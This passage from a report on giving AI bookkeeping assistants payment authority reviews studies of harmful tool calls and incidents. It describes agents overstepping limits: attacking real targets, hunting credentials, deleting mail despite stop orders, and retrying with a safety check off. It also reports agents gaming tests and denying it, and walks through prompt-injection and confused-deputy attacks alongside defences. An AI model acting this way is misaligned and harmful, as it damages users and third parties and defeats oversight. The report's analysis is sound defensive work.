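The other four did badly. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls fell from 100% to 81%. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once with one recipe, so a gentler recipe might have prevented some of these failures. Still, the results count against a strict separation between words and actions. They also give an owner little to rely on, because the best of the successful models still made more than a quarter of the harmful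 calls, and a tool that reads web pages is a much milder test than one that moves money.

### Newer models on longer tasks

Newer models have replaced all those tested in the three studies. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026, and Gupta and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues used small or older open models that were already far less capable than the leading ones. The studies' percentages shouldn't be applied to an assistant bought in December. The better evidence on newer models comes from hacking tests, which are very different from bookkeeping but involve long tasks with real tools.

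The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The exercise involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

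During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation to find out how much this mattered. They edited the summary that periodically replaces the model's history in a task this long, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

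With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said this would do harm. For some models, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on the exact question, but interviewing the models would have made most of them look better than they were.

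A second experiment put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low figures are harder to interpret than the high ones. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. GPT-5.5 scored zero mainly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, and the harm was seldom the deciding factor in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better with real targets, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its tool calls were fabricated.

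Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four similar accidents in the company's own testing, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July Anthropic had reported that Claude seemed to think its targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The models had tended to ignore or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that let them continue with the task.

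One experiment makes this fairly convincing. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been while pursuing its goal. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted one. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Models evidently differ in whether better information will stop them.

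Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, found no other incident as serious. But the company's checks before release had not revealed the problem. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted bounds. A bookkeeping assistant could also find itself without a permitted solution if a bill above its limit is due today and the owner is on a plane.

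Asking a model afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five models all cheated on AISI's hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, covers more ordinary work. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

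OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Because Google's two models differ so much, knowing who made a model is no substitute for testing it. A news report in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Such rates can help an owner choose a model, but they don't measure how often that model will pay a forged invoice.

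### A test before granting authority

The owner, or more likely the supplier of the bookkeeping software, can borrow these studies' methods. The test should use the exact model, standing instructions and tool descriptions that the firm will use, but replace the payment tool with an imitation that records orders without sending money.

1. **Write matched requests.** Each harmful case needs a chat version ("should I pay this?") and a version in which the assistant has the payment tool and a batch of invoices to process. Cases should include a duplicate, a changed account number, a $14,000 bill when the limit is $10,000, and an invoice with instructions to the assistant hidden in it. At least one should offer no permitted way to finish the job.
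2. **Score the attempted calls.** A simple rule can flag any payment order above the limit, to an unverified account, or for an invoice already paid. It should do so before any blocking software or automated reviewer steps in. The written reply gets its own score, because "I have not paid this invoice" next to a payment order is exactly the failure to look for.
3. **Include harmless controls.** For each bad invoice, the test needs a similar one that the assistant ought to pay. Nawal and colleagues found that changing what a request asked the model to do affected its calls more than changing the topic did (19 points against 8), so a control should keep the supplier and the amount and alter only the thing that makes payment wrong. An assistant that pays neither invoice has shown that it is timid, which is different from being careful.
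4. **Vary the wording and repeat.** The owner will phrase requests differently on different days, and a model's response to the same prompt can change from one run to the next.

Testing both versions of each request helps show where a failure lies. A wrong answer in chat suggests that the model can't identify the problem, in which case it shouldn't be advising on such invoices either. If it answers correctly but then pays the invoice, it has failed to apply its answer when acting, and a stricter limit on the payment tool may help more than improving its advice.

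Suppose the assistant passes every harmful case. How much has the owner learned? Let q be the unknown probability that it attempts a bad payment in a harmful case, and n the number of cases. If the cases are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of q that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

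The firm receives 48 bad invoices a year at $1,500 each, so the bound translates into money:

| Harmful cases, no failures | Upper bound on q | Bad payments a year at that rate | Loss a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6.7 | $10,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2.3 | $3,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.5 | $700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | $70 |

An assistant that passes 20 tests without a failure could still pay about one bad invoice in seven. Three hundred tests are a reasonable target for a software supplier, though probably not for an owner working alone. If one of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. An owner who then rewrites the instructions needs to test them on new cases, because passing the cases that prompted the rewrite proves little.

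Repeating a test case gives less evidence than adding a new one. In Cartagena and Teixeira's legitimate scenarios, Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs, which by this formula gives a bound of 0.5%. But those runs came from only 12 scenarios under different conditions. If every run of a given scenario had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 12 and the bound 22%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, and 300 different invoices give much more evidence than ten invoices run 30 times each.

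The formula also assumes that the test resembles the job. Real forgers will try things the owner didn't think of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. Slightly altered copies of the firm's past invoices are harder to recognise as a test than obvious fakes. Once the assistant is live, the owner can add to n by occasionally slipping in a false invoice that lists a second account belonging to the firm, so that any money the assistant pays out stays with the firm.

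## Stating what the assistant may do

Testers can count a payment as unauthorised only if the owner has decided which payments the assistant may make. The owner does this by writing a mandate, a statement of what the assistant may do, for what purpose, within which limits and for how long. Many owners would start with one sentence, such as "pay the bills when they're due", and a capable model would handle most of the 400 invoices sensibly from that. But the sentence doesn't cover what to do when a supplier's account number changes, or whether the assistant may use the firm's overdraft to pay a bill on time.

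### The parts of a mandate

A mandate for the bookkeeping assistant could have seven parts:

| Part | The owner's wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay what the firm really owes its suppliers, on time, and keep enough in the account for wages. |
| Permitted actions | Read the invoice inbox, match invoices to orders, make payments from the main account, and email suppliers with questions about their invoices. |
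| Limits on amount and target | Pay up to $10,000 per invoice and $80,000 per week, only to account numbers on the verified list. Leave at least $30,000 in the account. |
| Forbidden actions | Don't change the verified list, split an invoice into smaller payments, borrow money, or use any login I haven't given you. |
| Matters to refer back | Ask me about larger invoices, new suppliers, changed account numbers, and bills more than twice the supplier's usual amount. If I don't answer, don't pay, even if there's a late fee. |
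| Duration | This lasts until 31 March 2027, or until I tell you to stop. |
| Who may change it | Only I can, on the settings page. Instructions in invoices and emails don't count. |

The purpose helps the assistant interpret the other lines, but it doesn't permit anything by itself. Suppose the $14,000 roofing bill is due today and the owner is on a plane. An assistant that treated the purpose as permission might pay the roofer in two installments of $7,000, each under the limit. The ban on splitting invoices rules this out, and the line about unanswered questions covers what the assistant may do instead. The owner may owe a late fee, but that matters less than having an assistant that doesn't look for ways around its limits.

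The owner can't give the assistant more authority than the owner has. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the authority to use an automated proxy as revocable and limited to what the account holder may already do. If the owner's business partner has to co-sign payments above $25,000, the owner can't authorise the assistant to make them without the partner's signature. The bank may also object to software operating the account. The paper uses an economic model to examine who should make the final decision about such access, and it favours protecting access for proxies that meet a certified safety standard.

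Some of the mandate can be written so that software can check it. An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, suggested a record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on each tool, and additional details in free text. The purpose would have to go in the free text, where its effect depends on how the model interprets it. The payment software must also apply the limits, because recording them in the mandate does not enforce them.

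How much the owner should spell out depends on the task. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. It makes exceptions where errors are so serious that predictability matters most, and where the lack of a firm rule would invite manipulation. Both exceptions apply to account numbers, so the owner should make the verified list a flat rule. The owner can leave the wording of emails to suppliers to the assistant.

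The assistant can also draft the statement of what it may do, since an owner who would never write seven lines may well correct the mistakes in a draft. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and says to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists what it plans to reserve, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks for corrections.

### Serving the goal without permission

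No mandate covers everything, and the hardest cases arise when an unlisted action would help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives five examples of overreach, adapted from the company's internal log of its models' misbehaviour. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and auto mode is a setting in which another model reviews its riskier actions. The last column is an interpretation based on Anthropic's reasons for blocking each action.

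| The user's request or task | What the agent did | What the user had authorised |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project) | Listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them | Some tidying, possibly only on the user's own computer |
| A task interrupted by a login error | Searched through settings and files for other credentials | The task, using the credentials already provided |
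| "Cancel my job" (a program running on shared computers) | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Cancelling the user's own job, once the agent knew which one that was |
| Debugging a script | Prepared to post the script to an outside code-sharing service | Debugging, without sending the script elsewhere |
| Deploying software (putting it into use) | Tried again with the safety check turned off after the check failed | Deployment if the check passed |

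In the branches and job cases, the user asked for that kind of action but hadn't identified the target. In the other three, the agent chose a means the user hadn't offered. None of the five involved hostile reasoning, which makes overreach hard to spot because it looks like ordinary problem-solving taken too far.

All five could happen in bookkeeping. An assistant told to clear out old invoices might delete records that the accountant still needs. If its bank login fails, it might find the owner's personal password in an old email. If asked to cancel the payment to Miller, it might cancel a payment to a different Miller. It might upload a blurry invoice to a public website that sharpens scans, or resubmit a payment with the bank's duplicate warning turned off.

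Anthropic's reviewer treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, the question "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. This strict rule applies only to actions that could do real damage, and the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. If the rule covered every step, the agent would have no discretion, because it chooses nearly every step of its work. The firm could likewise let the assistant match invoices however it chooses, but apply the strict rule to sending money.

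Even the strict rule is difficult to apply. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, one user said to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, but that approval didn't cover later actions.

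### A formula for the limits

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, express the boundary mathematically. They call the set of actions that an assistant may take without asking its "delegation envelope". An action a belongs to the envelope D if it meets four conditions:

D = {a : S(a) and E(a) and M(a) and I(a)}

- S(a): the action is what the user asked for.
- E(a): the assistant relied on permitted, current information.
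- M(a): the assistant followed a permitted procedure.
- I(a): the assistant has the authority to do it.

In their example, the assistant is asked to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use seat information less than 15 minutes old and the current version of the company's travel policy. Within those limits, it can put a fare on hold and draft a notification, but it can't buy the ticket. Holding even a suitable flight is therefore unauthorised if the assistant relied on an outdated policy to choose it.

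An assistant can seldom be certain that all four conditions hold, so a second version of the formula requires enough confidence for the action's severity:

Pr[S(a) and E(a) and M(a) and I(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is a score for how severe the action is, and α is the confidence required at that score. The required confidence never decreases as severity increases.

Suppose the assistant is considering an invoice from a known supplier and makes these estimates:

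| Condition | What it means for this invoice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S | The owner wants the firm to pay bills like this one | 99% |
| E | The invoice is genuine and the order record is up to date | 97% |
| M | The assistant has completed the duplicate check correctly | 99% |
| I | The payment is within the mandate | 99% |

If the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 94.1%. Suppose the owner requires 90% confidence for payments under $1,000 and 98% for those above $5,000. The assistant would then pay an $800 invoice but ask the owner before paying a $9,000 one.

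The conditions may not be independent, since a forged invoice could make several of them fail together. The probability could be anywhere from 94% to 97%, depending on how much the failures overlap. With a threshold of 95%, the assistant couldn't tell from these estimates whether to pay.

The formula also doesn't specify the threshold. Even a 90% requirement would let the assistant pay $800 at 94% confidence, risking an average loss of about $48, if any failure costs the full amount, to save the owner three minutes. The severity score has no unit either, and the damage from emailing one supplier's prices to another is hard to measure, unlike the size of a payment. The probabilities would probably come from the model itself. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and an overconfident model would pass a threshold it should fail.

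Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, because checking actions one at a time isn't enough. For example, a company may let the same person draft or approve payments but forbid them to do both for the same payment. The condition can cover the order of steps and the total risk. The firm's weekly cap and minimum balance are conditions of this kind.

They also propose measuring how stable the envelope is when someone rewords the mandate. Suppose the assistant would pay 380 invoices under the original wording and 370 of the same ones under a paraphrase. The two wordings differ on ten of the 380 invoices that at least one would allow, so the stability is 1 − 10/380, or 97.4%. The owner's software supplier could run this check without moving any money, and the ten invoices would show which lines of the mandate are unclear.

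The paper presents a framework and reports no experiments, so nobody has yet shown that assistants with such envelopes overreach less. It also notes that "authorised" means only that an action complies with the stated policy, which may itself be bad.

### Actual authority in agency law

Agency law has long governed what human agents may do when their instructions don't cover a situation. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of American law that courts often consult, calls the person an agent acts for the "principal". An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. This belief must be based on what the principal has said or done. Authority also extends to steps that are necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

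This rule allows more than Anthropic's. Suppose the user who said "cancel my job" had only one job running. A human assistant could look it up and cancel it without asking. Anthropic's reviewer might block an agent from doing the same, because it doesn't receive the agent's search results and so can't check whether the agent found the job's name or made it up.

The rule can also allow less than a written mandate does. Suppose the owner emails the assistant on Monday to say that the pipe the plumber worked on still leaks, and the $4,000 invoice arrives on Thursday. The plumber is on the verified list, the amount is under the limit and the mandate hasn't expired, but a reasonable agent would no longer believe that the owner wants to pay the invoice. Armesto and Kolb's formula gives the same result only if the assistant takes Monday's email into account when it estimates S.

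The Restatement has something like the formula's rising standard, though without a numerical threshold. Its commentary warns agents against reading general instructions as permission for acts with major legal consequences, such as pledging the principal's property as security for a debt. An assistant told to pay bills on time therefore shouldn't take out a loan to do so, even if its instructions don't mention loans.

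The legal rule is a good guide to reading the mandate, but there are two reasons not to rely on it alone or use it in place of a spending limit. First, it assumes that the agent judges what is reasonable much as other people do, whereas the Claude models in Anthropic's hacking incidents misread evidence in ways that let them carry on with the task. Second, a court decides whether a belief was reasonable only after the event, when the forger may already have the money. The rule is also only an analogy here, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

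### What developers tell their models

Developers have to train a model to interpret instructions before they know what any particular user will want. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks it to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeping assistant that notices the firm is paying for two phone contracts should tell the owner and leave both contracts alone. If Claude can't find a proper way to make a program pass its tests, it should say so instead of rigging the program to pass. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

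OpenAI's 2025 edition was stricter about actions. The user and the assistant had to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. The assistant could not exceed this scope even if doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. If the scope was too narrow for the task, it had to tell the user and ask for approval. Every scope needed a time limit, after which the assistant had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

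One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles Anthropic's branches case. A user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and deleting old promotions. The assistant offers to show a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. This takes one question, and the user gets a tidy inbox whichever they choose.

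OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but several of the changes affect delegated authority:

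- The model should not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This would cover a bookkeeping assistant that asks another AI to make a payment it may not make itself.
- If it expects that the user would regret a request on reflection, it should raise the point. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made.
- Controlling side effects is now a default that a user can explicitly override, where it used to be a rule that nobody could. An owner who writes "just get it done, whatever it takes" may be giving up more protection than they realise.
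- The model must treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This remains at the highest level of authority.

The second change limits how far the legal idea of reasonable belief applies. The owner has told the assistant to ask before making the $14,000 roofing payment, so it has to ask even if it correctly predicts that the owner would approve.

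Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. An owner can learn from these documents what the developer intended, but still needs to test whether the assistant asks when it should.

### Training a model to ask, and asking too much

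In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) suspected that ordinary training discourages models from asking clarifying questions. Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies. Those people see only the conversation so far, so they tend to prefer a confident answer to a question, even if the answer misunderstands the request.

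Their solution was to judge a reply by the conversation that followed. They simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question, let them respond to the model's clarifying question, and checked whether each got the answer they wanted. Models trained on these judgments scored 5% better at giving the different users their intended answers than models trained in the standard way. The researchers also trained models to answer directly when no clarifying question was needed.

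*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to longer collaborations by simulating the rest of a conversation and rewarding replies that led to a good result. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, which suggests that a well-chosen question can save more time than it takes.

Both experiments trained models for conversation, where the user can usually correct a wrong guess with another message. A wrong guess about a payment can cost thousands of dollars, so a bookkeeping assistant should ask more readily than these models learned to. A model that learns to ask questions in chat may also fail to ask them before making tool calls, just as refusals learned in chat often fail to carry over. The owner's test should therefore include unclear instructions as well as harmful invoices, and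 check whether the assistant asks before it orders the payment.

But an assistant can also ask too often. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Armesto and Kolb treat needless questions about permitted actions as a failure in their own right, and they propose two measures that need to be used together. Escalation precision is the share of questions that were worth asking, either because the answer changed the outcome or because the action required approval anyway. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing a person in which the assistant asked before acting.

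Suppose 23 invoices a month need the owner's attention: the 20 above $10,000, one of which is bad, and the three bad ones below it. Two assistants both refer all the large invoices to the owner but differ in how readily they ask about the small ones:

| | Selective assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | 30 | 100 |
| Questions worth asking | 21 | 22 |
| Precision | 70% | 22% |
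| Recall | 91% | 96% |
| Owner's time at three minutes each | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |

The cautious assistant shows the owner one more bad invoice, worth about $790, but requires three and a half more hours of work. That gain also depends on the owner still reading carefully. OpenAI's 2025 edition warned that constant requests for confirmation could get users into the habit of approving everything. If the owner catches 70% of the bad invoices among 30 questions but only 50% among 100, the selective assistant prevents about $11,100 in losses and the cautious one about $8,300.

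The assistant can reduce the number of questions by asking the most important ones before it starts and grouping the rest. It can also suggest changes to the mandate. If the electricity bill has needed approval every winter because it was more than twice the usual amount, and the owner has approved it each time, the assistant could propose a higher limit for that supplier from December to February. It should wait for the owner to accept the change, because approving several individual bills doesn't create a new rule.

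## Limiting permissions in agent frameworks

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's email and carried on while she told it to stop. Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to Fortune (2026). In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she had asked OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to replace its history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

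At 6:00 pm she asked OpenClaw what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals. It kept running commands, including one with the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Her instruction was clear, and compaction could have dropped a seven-part mandate just as easily. Her orders to stop were also only text for the model to process. The agent needed only read access to her mail to suggest deletions. If its connection had been read-only, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, no matter what the model had lost from its context.

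### How software limits an agent

A read-only connection applies the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s and holds that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The main reason to apply it to AI is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons (Noyan, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, applies the principle to the tools an agent can see, the inputs it can give them, the data it gets back and the rights it passes on. For example, a bookkeeping assistant needs a tool for making payments but not one for applying for loans.

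The assistant also needs its own identity. If it logs in with the owner's password, it can do everything the owner can, and the bank's records won't show which of them made a payment. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that agents should never impersonate users and should act only under a user's delegation. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

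OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to someone's account. To connect an assistant to a bank account, for example, the owner logs in at the bank, which displays the permissions the assistant's software has requested. If the owner agrees, the bank issues an access token, a string of characters that the software presents with each request, so the software never receives the password. The token carries scopes, which name the kinds of operation it covers, and it expires after a set time, which limits how long a thief could use it. Ordinary scopes are coarse, though. A scope that permits sending email doesn't restrict the recipients or the purpose, so a token that lets the assistant email suppliers also lets it email anyone else.

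When an assistant passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent should receive narrower rights than the first, a practice called attenuation. For example, a sub-agent that reads invoices for the bookkeeping assistant needs access only to the inbox. Some tokens, such as macaroons, support this directly because a holder can add restrictions before passing one on, and the next holder can't remove them. Ibrahim and Li consider OAuth a poor fit for long chains because each further delegation needs another nested token, and because a token's contents stay fixed after the bank issues it, even if circumstances change.

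Rules can restrict tool calls more finely than scopes do. A user of Claude Code can write rules that allow particular actions, deny them, or require the user's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. For the bookkeeping assistant, the software could deny payments to accounts outside the verified list, require approval for payments above $10,000, and allow the rest.

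A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach while it runs. If the assistant writes and runs a script to compare two spreadsheets, the sandbox can keep the script away from the payroll folder and the internet. This works even if the rules don't cover the script. But a sandbox can't block an improper payment while allowing a proper one, because both use the same permitted connection.

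The last place to check a call is between the model and the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting the two. A program called an MCP server offers tools and carries out calls to them. It can check each call first, and a firm can also put separate checking software in front of it. Surapani and colleagues describe how the July 2026 revision of MCP tightened these checks. A token must now name the server it is for, so one issued for the invoice inbox won't work on the payment server. If a call needs a scope the token lacks, the server returns an error and the software can request the extra scope. An agent can therefore start with few permissions and gain more only when a task requires them. MCP covers only the connection between the agent's software and the server, so the server still has no record of what the owner originally asked for.

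### One payment through all the checks

Suppose a stationery supplier on the verified list sends an invoice for $2,400. The payment goes through these steps:

1. **Narrowed rights.** The sub-agent reads the invoice and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. It has no payment tool, so hidden text in the invoice can't make it send money.
2. **The tool call.** The main assistant matches the invoice to an order and produces a payment call.
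3. **Rules.** The software finds the account on the verified list and the amount below $10,000, so it allows the call. It would have denied a changed account number and held a $14,000 bill for the owner.
4. **Sandbox.** The call leaves through the only connections the sandbox permits, which lead to the firm's mail and payment servers. An attempt to upload the invoice to an outside website would fail.
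5. **Identity and token.** The payment server confirms that the token belongs to the assistant, covers payments and hasn't expired.
6. **Checkpoint.** The server checks the payee and amount again, and adds $2,400 to the $31,000 the assistant has already paid today. The new total of $33,400 is under a daily cap of $40,000.
7. **The bank.** The server, which holds the bank credential, sends the order. The bank applies whatever limits the owner has set there and pays.

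Some of these checks overlap because each has access to different information. The assistant's own software has the invoice and the owner's request, but a call made by another route would bypass it. The bank can stop any payment from the account but receives only a valid order for $2,400. Surapani and colleagues find throughout the field that checks closer to the model have more context but are easier to bypass.

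Training models to refuse improper instructions reduces the number of bad tool calls that reach the permission checks. It can't replace the checks, because a model that an attacker has fooled would have to catch its own mistake.

### Why reading strangers' mail calls for narrower rights

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the finance sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service correctly identifies the caller but can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

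Prompt injection can be seen as a problem of authority. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of, for example, an invoice as text in the same context, and nothing in that context reliably stops the model from following instructions in the invoice. If it follows them, the damage depends on which tools the agent has.

Filters that look for suspicious text help, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter and a well-trained model together stop 98% of prompt injections, and the attacker sends 50 different ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

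Limits on authority can stop an attack without recognising it. In another of Surapani and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to fetch the salary and then to send an email. The checkpoint blocks both calls because the user authorised neither, and it would have done so even if the invitation had looked innocent.

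An assistant that acts also needs narrower read access than one that only advises. A bookkeeping assistant might be able to read invoices, payroll and the owner's private mail. If it can only give advice and can't open web pages, planted text can't make it send those files to anyone. (Web access would matter because a web address can carry data out.) If the assistant also has an email tool, one malicious invoice could get it to send the payroll to a stranger. An assistant that can write to outsiders should therefore have access to as little private data as its work permits.

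Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted text should need fresh authorisation before it changes anything. A bookkeeping agent would then need approval for every payment, because every invoice comes from outside the business. A more practical option is to separate the part of the system that reads invoices from the part that decides what to do.

### CaMeL, Progent and MiniScope

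CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes this separation thoroughly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe it as keeping planning apart from data processing. For the bookkeeping assistant it could work like this:

1. A planning model receives only the owner's instruction, "pay this week's invoices", and turns it into a short program: read each invoice, find the supplier on the verified list, pay the amount due.
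2. A second model reads the invoices and fills in the supplier and amount. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a policy. For example, the policy could require that an account number come from the verified list and never from an invoice.

Hidden text can't add a step to the program because the planning model never reads it. The invoice can still contain a false amount, so CaMeL doesn't remove the need to match invoices to orders. The design is also less suited to requests like "do whatever my accountant asks in her email", where the plan has to come from the email.

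*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by changing the rules as the work proceeds. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Ordinary software checks every call and blocks any that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the proposal would allow anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but any that add permissions need approval.

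Suppose the accountant asks the agent by email to pay the quarterly tax bill. Progent's model would propose a rule allowing that one payment, and the owner would approve it. If an injected message then caused the model to propose allowing a payment to a stranger, the solver would also identify that as an expansion of permissions, and the owner could refuse.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the operations each OAuth scope covers to work out which scopes contain others. When the agent submits a plan, the software calculates the smallest set of scopes the plan needs and asks the user for any that are missing, much as a phone asks whether an app may use the camera. The user can allow a scope once or always. The calculation matters because language models are unreliable at choosing minimal permissions themselves. Leading commercial models found the best set for 70–83% of requests,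 and open models for 20–34%. *MiniScope* also found six real connectors that requested more access than they needed.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a still narrower scheme, PAuth, which ties each authorisation to the exact operation and inputs the user's task implies, so permission to pay one bill covers only that bill.

| System | Security result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the plan | Requires rebuilding the agent, and some tasks go unfinished, according to Shi and colleagues |
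| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | Task completion stayed about the same; 6% of rule changes on the first benchmark needed approval |
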